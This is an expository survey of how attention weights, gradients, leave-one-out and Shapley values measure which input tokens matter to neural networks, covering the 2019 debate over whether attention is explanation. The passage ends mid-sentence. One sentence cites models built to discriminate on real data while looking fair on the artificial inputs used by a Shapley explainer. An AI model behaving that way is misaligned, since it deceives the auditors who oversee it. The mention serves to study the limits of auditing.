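# Attention weights and information flow as measures of which inputs matter to a neural network

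## Relevance scores and how attention moves information

A relevance score estimates how much one part of an input mattered to one output of a neural network. In language models, these parts are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the scores are often used to colour a text so that the tokens behind an answer stand out. Some researchers obtain the scores by deleting or replacing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are an example of this approach. Others take the scores from the network's own processing, mainly from its attention weights, which set how much each position in a text draws from the others. Attention weights require almost no extra computation because the network produces them anyway, and people have used them as a measure of importance since 2014. In 2019, several experiments cast doubt on this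 use and started a debate, which *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) follows across several research areas.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, receives a paragraph about an American football game and is asked how many yards Neil Rackers' shortest field goal covered. In the paragraph, Rackers kicks field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and other players score touchdowns of 8, 55, 11, 2, 12 and 28 yards. The model correctly answers 21 yards and adds a sentence that lists all three kicks. Its answer may have depended on several words besides the obvious "21". 21 is the shortest only in comparison with 27 and 25, the name Rackers separates his kicks from the touchdowns, and if the question said "longest" instead of "shortest", the right answer would be 27.

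Given input tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and one particular output, a scoring method returns a list of real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one per token. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this as the most common form of explanation by highlighting. Some methods give signed scores, which separate the tokens that pushed a prediction up from those that pushed it down. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition. Scores can also apply to whole sentences or paragraphs, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow. A list of separate numbers cannot record a joint effect, such as that of "21" and "Rackers", which matter together. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recommend scores of this kind to model developers but grant that such a list explains a prediction "only in a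 very narrow sense".

The model's answer may also come from its training rather than from the paragraph. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built test cases for this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. In one, the paragraph places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the paragraph, and one that answers "Newport" has presumably used its memory, so a good score should rank the paragraph's tokens higher when the answer is Ankara. Across five models and four datasets, scores from attention weights did poorly in most settings, and every method tested became less accurate as the paragraph got longer. The test requires the paragraph and memory to conflict, because when both contain the answer, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. In such cases,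 a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors) in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the answer to the paragraph 87.1% of the time.

### Faithful and plausible scores

Faithfulness is how well a score reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the score looks to people. A colouring that picked out "Rackers", "shortest" and "21" would be plausible regardless of what the network had done with those words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two properties should be kept strictly apart. They worry that a judge may be in the worst position when a prediction that a defendant will reoffend comes with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

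They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system, since the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, and yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them. So neither human approval nor human success can establish faithfulness. (Sun counts success at a task as a property of its own, utility.)

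It is less clear what could establish this. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, point out that no ground truth exists for relevance in general. If a score for a photograph of a locomotive highlights the tracks, the score may be wrong, or the network may really recognise trains by their tracks, and we can't tell which by looking at the picture. The Ankara cases avoid this problem because the evidence for what the model used comes from its own answer, not from an annotator's opinion of what ought to matter. But they work only for questions where the answer reveals what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no score will ever be perfectly faithful, since any score simplifies, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the model, the task and the input.

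### Attention, step by step

Most current language models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

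Suppose position $i$ is reading. The attention block multiplies its vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each position it can read by two other learned matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Query and key determine how much position $i$ reads from position $j$, and the value vector is what it receives. The match between query and key is their dot product, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. (Without the division, long vectors tend to give large products, which leave the next step with almost no gradient for training.) The softmax function then turns the matches into shares:

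$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

These shares are the attention weights. For three positions with scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each reader's weights always sum to 1, even when no key matches well. In that case, much of the weight can go to an attention sink, a position that receives large weights despite having little content.

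The block next multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the sum back to the width of $x_i$. Since matrix multiplication is linear, one can just as well apply the output matrix to each term before adding. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the output as a sum over positions:

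$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $W_V$ is the matrix that produces value vectors, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that some models leave out. Each term $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ is a contribution, the vector that position $j$ adds to position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is one of its two factors, so a large weight adds very little when the vector $f(x_j)$ is very short.

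One set of these matrices makes up an attention head. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original Transformer, and adds their outputs. The heads can put their weights on very different positions. While Phi-3.5-mini writes the sentence that lists Rackers' kicks, head 4 of layer 19 puts large weights on "27", "21" and "25", whereas head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the paragraph. So there is no single attention weight on "21". A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 weights for each pair of positions, and a plain average counts the informative head the same as each of the other 1,023.

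Attention adds to $x_i$ and does not replace it. A residual connection carries the old vector past the block unchanged, so that the position leaves the block with

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\, f^{h}(x_j)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The feed-forward block follows, with a residual connection of its own. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function (the original Transformer sets negative entries to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to what was there. Nothing crosses between positions at this stage, though the block can change what a vector encodes. Models also rescale the vectors around each block, which complicates the algebra somewhat. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out what follows: the final vector at the last position is the sum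 of that position's starting vector and everything that heads and feed-forward blocks have added to it on the way up. One last matrix turns this sum into a score for each possible next token.

After the first layer, however, $x_j$ also contains information from the other positions that $j$ could read. A high weight on the position of "21" in layer 19 is therefore a weight on all the information held there, which may well include information from "Rackers" and "field goal". *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) treats the places where vectors are added as nodes in a graph and the connections between them as edges. With 100 tokens, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, which relevance scores reduce to 100 numbers, one per token.

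Transformers also differ in which positions can attend to which. In an encoder, such as BERT, every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, such as the GPT and Llama models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero. As a result, every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. The original Transformer joined an encoder for the source sentence to a decoder for the translation.

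### Attention on top of a recurrent network

The first experiments on attention as explanation mostly used an older design, the recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a vector, its state, at each step. Early translation systems of this kind had to compress the whole source sentence into one vector, and they translated long sentences poorly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead ran one recurrent network forwards and another backwards over the sentence, and joined their two states at each word into a vector $h_j$. The system then computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for every word of the translation. They described the weights as reflecting the importance of each $h_j$. Their plot of the weights for "European Economic Area" shows that when the system wrote the French "zone", it put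 its weight on "Area", skipping the two words before it.

For classification and question answering, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the usual version. A two-way recurrent encoder produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A similarity function compares each $h_t$ with a query, which in question answering is the encoded question, and a softmax turns the results into weights $\alpha_t$. A single output layer with parameters $\theta$ and an output function $\sigma$ then makes the prediction:

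$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Each weight applies to a vector $h_t$, which Bahdanau and colleagues note holds information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words. A large weight at "21" is therefore a weight on "21" in its context. This makes it hard to treat the weights as shares of responsibility, although they look like shares because there is one per word and little computation separates them from the output. The same difficulty arises in a Transformer after its first layer.

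### Absence and use

How much a token matters can mean two things. The first is how much the output would change if the token were absent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence this way, and the simplest measure is leave-one-out, the change in output when one token is removed and the others stay. The second is what the model took from the token while producing the output, which concerns only the run that actually happened and involves no altered input.

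Removing an input and tallying its contributions can give different answers about whether it matters. Deleting "25" from the football paragraph leaves 21 as the shortest kick, so the answer should stay the same, although the model may well have compared all three distances to reach it. If a paragraph gives a fact twice, deleting either mention may change nothing even when the model used both. Conversely, the word "shortest" might affect the answer mainly through queries and keys, by changing which number later positions read, and pass on little content itself. Deleting it could then change the answer a great deal, while a tally of contributions that treats the attention weights as fixed would give it a low score. Bastings and Filippova also point out that a sentence with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

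Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found the same split among attention heads. They tested sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had looked for the responsible heads by intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal quantity, and had compared such sentences with versions that contain three different names. Ferrando and Voita traced contributions and found most of the same heads, plus several that were active nearly every time. The extra heads disappeared from the results when they subtracted those for the three-name sentences. These heads contribute equally to the prediction in both kinds of sentence, so interventions that rely on this comparison do not pick them out.

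Relevance scores can also come from gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a token's vector. Bastings and Filippova call this sensitivity and distinguish it from saliency, the effect of the word that is actually there. Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector gives an estimate of saliency.

Researchers studying what a model uses from its input often refer to information flow, but they use the term in three senses. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat information as traveling along paths of attention weights from the input tokens up through the layers. Ferrando and Voita trace the vectors that positions and blocks add to one another. Schulz and colleagues mean information in the statistical sense. They mix noise into a network's internal signals and measure, in bits, how much information must still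 get through to preserve the prediction.

Most tests of attention and flow scores use rank correlation to compare them with removal or gradient scores. Rank correlation depends only on the order in which two methods rank the tokens. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of token pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two methods agree on three pairs out of four.

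## Relevance measured by removal: leave-one-out and Shapley values

Removal methods only compare outputs with and without certain tokens, so they need no access to the network's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 published methods that work this way. They differ in how they remove part of the input, which aspect of the output they measure, and how they combine the measurements into scores.

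The method of removal and the measured output together fix a payoff function $v$, which gives a number to every subset of the tokens. For example, $v(S)$ might be the probability of a positive verdict when the model has only the tokens in $S$, or the log-probability of the answer it gave to the full text. With $N$ for the full set of $n$ tokens, the leave-one-out score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

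The Shapley value also takes into account what token $i$ adds to smaller sets. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way for players to share the winnings of a joint game. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in a random order, each going to its usual place in the text, and noting how much the payoff changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all $n!$ orders. Grouping the orders by the set $S$ of tokens that arrive before $i$ gives

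$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. In $1/n$ of the orders, token $i$ comes last, and the change is its leave-one-out score.

Shapley justified this average with four conditions. The null player condition requires a score of zero for a token that never changes the payoff, whichever set it joins. Symmetry requires equal scores for two tokens that always make the same difference. Additivity requires that when the payoff is the sum of two others, a token's score is the sum of its scores for those two. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference in payoff between the full text and an empty one.

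Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. Apart from a constant, any payoff function is a sum of simple functions, each equal to a fixed amount $c$ when every token in a certain group is present and zero otherwise. For each simple function, tokens outside the group must get zero and tokens inside it must get equal shares that add up to $c$, so each member gets $c$ divided by the size of the group. Additivity then makes a token's Shapley value the sum of its shares over all the simple functions. Leave-one-out meets every condition except efficiency.

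In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that additivity should be one of the Shapley axioms, because the sum of two games means little. They cite game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient". Additivity seems easier to defend for language models, because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Additivity therefore makes a word's score for the whole sentence equal the sum of its scores for each token in it.

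### Two sufficient words

Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "delightful", and either one is enough for a positive verdict. The payoff is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. Leave-one-out gives both words $1 - 1 = 0$, because the other word is still there. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the words can be added. Each word raises the payoff from 0 to 1 when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, so each scores one half.

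Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, raise the same problem for redundant representations inside a network. If two representations play the same critical role but one would suffice, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the problem in teams of language-model agents, where removing an agent has no effect if a clone can do the same work.

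Now suppose the verdict is positive only when both words are present. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use this game to show that leave-one-out breaks efficiency, because each word scores 1 and the total is 2 for a payoff of 1. The Shapley values are one half each, just as they were when either word was enough, so they can't be used on their own to tell whether deleting "superb" would overturn the verdict. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, though it makes both words look irrelevant when either is enough.

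### Ways to remove a word

The simplest way to remove a token from a text is to delete it and close the gap. One can also replace it with a mask token (a symbol that stands for a hidden word) or a random word, or try many plausible words and average the outputs. These methods give different payoff functions, and therefore different scores.

Suppose a model reads the football paragraph and always answers with the shortest of Rackers' kicks. The payoff is 1 if the answer is 21 and 0 otherwise. Deleting "25" does not change the answer, so its leave-one-out score is 0. Now suppose we instead replace "25" with a whole number drawn at random from 18 to 57. Three of these forty numbers are below 21 and change the answer, so the average payoff drops to 0.925 and "25" scores 0.075. The score of "21" is 1 under deletion but 0.975 under random replacement, because one draw in forty puts 21 back. If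 we use a mask token, the score depends on how the model treats a hidden number. The model might ignore it, or might decline to answer because the hidden kick could have been the shortest.

I don't think any of these is the true score of "25", because deletion measures the effect of having one fewer kick and replacement measures the effect of a kick of a different length.

Some removals also damage the text. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of a prompt containing "Age: 50". Removing the token "5" can leave "Age: 0", and the model then reacts to an absurd age. *TabSHAP* therefore removes the whole entry at once. Averaging over plausible replacement words avoids broken text but takes more computation. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that one explanation method became ten times slower when a language model supplied the replacements, without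 significantly improving the explanations.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens on text classifiers built from BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. They used each method to remove the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the method itself had produced stranger inputs. Using mask tokens and blocking all attention to the removed positions both worked well. Accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and up to 10.45 points lower with zeros in place of a token's vector than with a mask token. Averaging over a language model's guesses for the missing tokens was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because plausible words add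 evidence of their own. By contrast, *SyntaxShap* (2024), which explains text generation by GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, found minimal differences between its masking strategies.

A further problem is that chatbots usually sample their words, so the same subset of a prompt can produce a different payoff on each run. When the Shapley values are added together, each intermediate subset's payoff appears with both plus and minus signs, and these terms cancel only if the payoff stays the same. Naudot and colleagues show that sampling a new answer each time breaks the efficiency condition. Storing one answer per subset and reusing it restores the condition, but they warn that this can make the model look less random than it is.

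### The cost of many runs

For a text of $n$ tokens, leave-one-out takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each missing token. An exact Shapley calculation takes one run for each of the $2^n$ subsets of tokens, which is 1,024 runs for ten tokens and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for a hundred. Attention weights need only the forward pass that processes the text.

In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders. Each order takes about $n$ runs, so a thousand orders for a hundred-token text still take about 100,000 runs, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky caution that the accuracy guarantees for such estimates can be quite loose. *TabSHAP* instead samples subsets and subtracts the average payoff of those without a feature from the average payoff of those with it. The result is close to the Banzhaf value, which, unlike the Shapley value, weights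 all subsets equally and does not satisfy efficiency. If a review had three words that each sufficed for a positive verdict, each word's Shapley value would be one third, but its Banzhaf value would be one quarter, so the Banzhaf values would add up to only three quarters.

A recent method greatly reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, at least in theory. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all $n$ scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a number of model calls that grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the prompt. The method gives each token a continuous variable that gradually reduces the attention it receives, rather than only keeping or removing the token, and expands the payoff as a Taylor series in these variables. One backward pass gives the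 linear terms for every token exactly. Derivatives along random directions estimate the higher terms, and the method then computes exact scores for the few tokens with the largest likely errors. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the guarantee requires the higher terms to shrink quickly, which is consistent with measurements on the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dependent words

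Hase and colleagues give an extreme example of Bastings and Filippova's worry about inputs unlike the training data. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which never occurred in training. The model's output for that input depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, and so does every score computed from that output. Kumar and colleagues note that the same weakness can be exploited deliberately. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs used by a popular Shapley method, so that the explanations looked harmless.

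To address this problem, Hase and colleagues also trained the model on such inputs, adding to each batch a copy of every text with at least half of its tokens removed. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared. This helps developers who can still change the training, but it does not explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

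Filling gaps with words that fit the rest of the text also makes inputs more natural, but it can credit words that the model ignores. Suppose a model answers the football question using "Rackers" and ignores "Neil". When both are missing, restoring "Neil" makes "Rackers" more likely to fill the gap beside it, which raises the average payoff and gives "Neil" a positive score. The null player condition does not prevent this, because it applies only to tokens that never affect the payoff, and "Neil" affects the payoff through the replacements. Drawing replacements without regard to the remaining words avoids this problem but brings back the unnatural inputs, a dilemma that Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22.

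Scores also depend on what counts as a separate part. Suppose a verdict requires two words, A and B, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If B occurs twice and either copy is enough, A's value rises to two thirds and each copy of B gets one sixth. If B occurs once but the model splits it into two tokens, both of them necessary, all three tokens get one third. A is necessary in all three cases, but its score ranges from one third to two thirds. Treating a whole word or phrase as one player removes the effect of splitting it into tokens, but someone still has to choose the groups.

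Kumar and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure as the repeated word. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, they argue that if a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Leave-one-out matches this preference, giving 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation, but it hides that the beetle needed at least one mutation. The Shapley values show that it did, giving two thirds to the temperature and one sixth to each mutation.

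When features nearly duplicate one another, equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features for a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. According to the paper, the Shapley calculation is correct for each model and is not the source of the problem.

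### What the axioms guarantee

The four conditions govern how to divide a payoff, but they do not ensure that the shares help with a practical question, such as how to change an outcome. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ gets 2, so the input has a Shapley value of 2. This person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers it.

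Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalise this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method that satisfies efficiency, which they call completeness, and that scores each feature as it would on its own when the model is a sum of separate effects. This includes SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning. For any two opposite behaviours near an input, such as the output rising or falling with a certain feature, a rich enough class of models contains one model with each behaviour and the same score for that feature. This is possible because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, which can be changed without affecting its behaviour nearby. A test that uses only the score to tell the two behaviours apart therefore can't guarantee a better result than random guessing.

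This is a worst case, which might not arise in trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. SHAP did little better than chance at showing whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients could do better on simple tables, but every method tested was close to chance on images. The theorem mainly concerns inputs that vary continuously, whereas a word is either present or absent. Still, the example of "superb" and "delightful" shows the same weakness on a small scale, because their Shapley values are the same whether deleting one word changes the output completely or not at all.

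Other objections depend on what relevance means. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that is enough to determine the prediction, and prove that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones. To see how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score, suppose a bank approves everyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and half of all applicants have each, independently. For an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the income alone guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. But if the payoff averages over the features left out, the missing guarantor has a Shapley value of −1/8, because knowing only that fact lowers the chance of approval from three quarters to one half. The score is a reasonable account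 of how this applicant differs from the average one, but it is misleading if read as an explanation of what secured the approval.

More recent papers study how much extra knowledge would make the scores useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs. They prove that SHAP scores are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but informative when the tree is shallow enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) adds to the explanation a region around the input in which the scores stay nearly constant. By efficiency, the scores add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, so the prediction must also stay nearly constant in that region.

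Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then querying the model directly. One extra run without a given word is enough to show whether removing it changes the verdict. Finding the smallest set of words that would produce the same verdict on their own can require searching many subsets, and neither leave-one-out scores nor Shapley values identify that set directly.

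## Whether attention weights explain a prediction: the arguments of 2019

Attention weights could replace many removal runs if the words with large weights were also the words whose removal changed the output. Before 2019, many papers displayed attention weights assuming this was true. Jain and Wallace tested it on classifiers of the time, which had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise the new weights would explain the original prediction equally well. In most of their experiments attention met neither condition, and they concluded that attention is not explanation.

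One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and put a large weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace then found another set of attention weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same probability. They argue that the two words can't both have been responsible for the prediction.

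### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, to answer questions about news articles or very short artificial stories, and to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The texts to be classified ranged from single sentences of film reviews to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. For contrast, they also trained networks without recurrence, in which the vector $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. For each text, they used Kendall's tau to compare the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores.

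On the film-review sentences, the average correlation between attention and gradients in the recurrent network was 0.40 for one class and 0.38 for the other, so the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups, where the network had to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.13, barely better than chance. Correlations with leave-one-out were similar, at 0.34 and 0.33 on the film-review sentences and 0.05 and 0.14 on the newsgroup posts. In networks without recurrence, the correlation with gradients was between 0.65 and 0.84 on every dataset except the news questions (0.48) and the sentence pairs (0.53 to 0.59).

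The difference follows partly from the algebra. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. For the classifier $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s)$, the gradient with respect to word $t$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function. In a recurrent network, word $t$ can affect every vector $h_s$, so its gradient depends on the weights at all positions. Without recurrence, only the term for $s = t$ remains, and the gradient is $\alpha_t$ times another factor. Some agreement between attention and gradients is therefore built into the simpler network, which makes 0.65 to 0.84 a rather generous standard for the recurrent one.

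Kendall's tau also counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations, but argue that these words should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out scores.

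The choice of coefficient still seems to matter a lot. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so a few large scores can outweigh many tiny ones. For their own recurrent networks, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 on the film-review sentences and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. The networks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a rise from about 0.1 to 0.72 suggests that much of the disagreement on 20 Newsgroups was over how to rank words that hardly mattered. But the correlation was only 0.16 when the network had to combine two facts from a story, and 0.19 when it had to decide whether two questions meant the same.

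In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation experiments convincing and object only to the other half of the argument.

### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace looked for alternative attention weights in two ways, both of which left the vectors $h_t$ and the output layer unchanged. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in output. For many texts the change was small, even when a single word had held most of the weight.

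They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. The main exception was a network that detected diabetes from discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, moving the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the summary were nearly decisive.

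A yes-or-no classifier leaves a great deal of room for such alternatives. The weights affect its output only through the number $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the score the output layer would give to position $t$ alone. A film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words on average, and therefore 179 weights. They have to sum to 1 and give the same weighted average of the scores, which still leaves at least 177 independent ways to change them without affecting the output at all. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both scored −4.6, all the weight could move from one to the other and the output would stay at 0.01. (Different weights can also give the same output inside a single Transformer head.)

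Wiegreffe and Pinter cite this freedom when they object to the premise itself. In their view, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false. The review with "superb" and "delightful" supports them, because either word is enough for a positive verdict and a highlight on either would be a correct partial explanation. "Waste" and "was" are harder to defend in this way. The vector at "was" may well hold information from "waste", but a reader who sees "was" highlighted can't know that. Jain and Wallace had already considered Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection and answered that if several explanations are plausible, the model should highlight all of them.

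How well the reply succeeds depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some definitions require only a plausible account of a decision, and under those a second account is not a problem. If an explanation must identify the words responsible for the prediction, they accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement and worth testing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to Jain and Wallace's evidence. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, and did not show that any network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore reject the replacements as rival explanations. Ju and colleagues, quoted in Bibal and colleagues' survey of the debate, go further and say that a network with manipulated weights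 "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

This objection is stronger against using the searched-for weights as explanations than against shuffling weights as an experiment. An intervention can measure how much the output depends on a quantity even if the network would never produce the altered value. If the output stays the same under nearly every shuffle, it depended little on the particular weights the network computed. Grimsley and colleagues, also in the survey, would reject even this use. They argue that one can't isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model, so attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation.

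### Four tests of learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the yes-or-no classification tasks. In the simplest, they trained the same recurrent network with the attention weights fixed at equal values for all words. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On AG News, where the task is to separate business from world news, the network scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. On 20 Newsgroups the scores were 0.942 and 0.934. The largest difference was on the diabetes task, where the scores were 0.775 and 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets could not be used to settle the question, since the networks did not need attention there, and dropped them from the other tests. This matters for interpreting the correlation of about 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups,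 the weakest in the original study, because learned attention made almost no difference on that task.

They trained eight networks that differed only in the random seed, to see how much attention varies when no one is trying to change it. The weights were surprisingly stable on the film-review sentences. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that the search had found for these patients less impressive.

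For the remaining two tests they needed rival weights that a real network would produce. They trained a second network to imitate the predictions of the original while moving its attention elsewhere, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new network, $b$ is the original, and TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two networks' attention weights become more different, and $\lambda$ sets how much this divergence counts. One set of parameters has to work for every text, which the earlier search did not require.

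Such adversaries do exist. On IMDb, one reached an F1 score of 0.906. Its predictions differed from the original model's by 0.014 on average, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.405. The results on the other three datasets were similar. But pushing the weights further apart usually made the predictions worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the impression left by the earlier search "a considerable exaggeration". For one positive review, that search had put all the weight on a single odd word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

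In the last test, they used attention weights to guide a much simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. They fixed the weights for each text in advance, trained the simple network with them and measured its F1 score:

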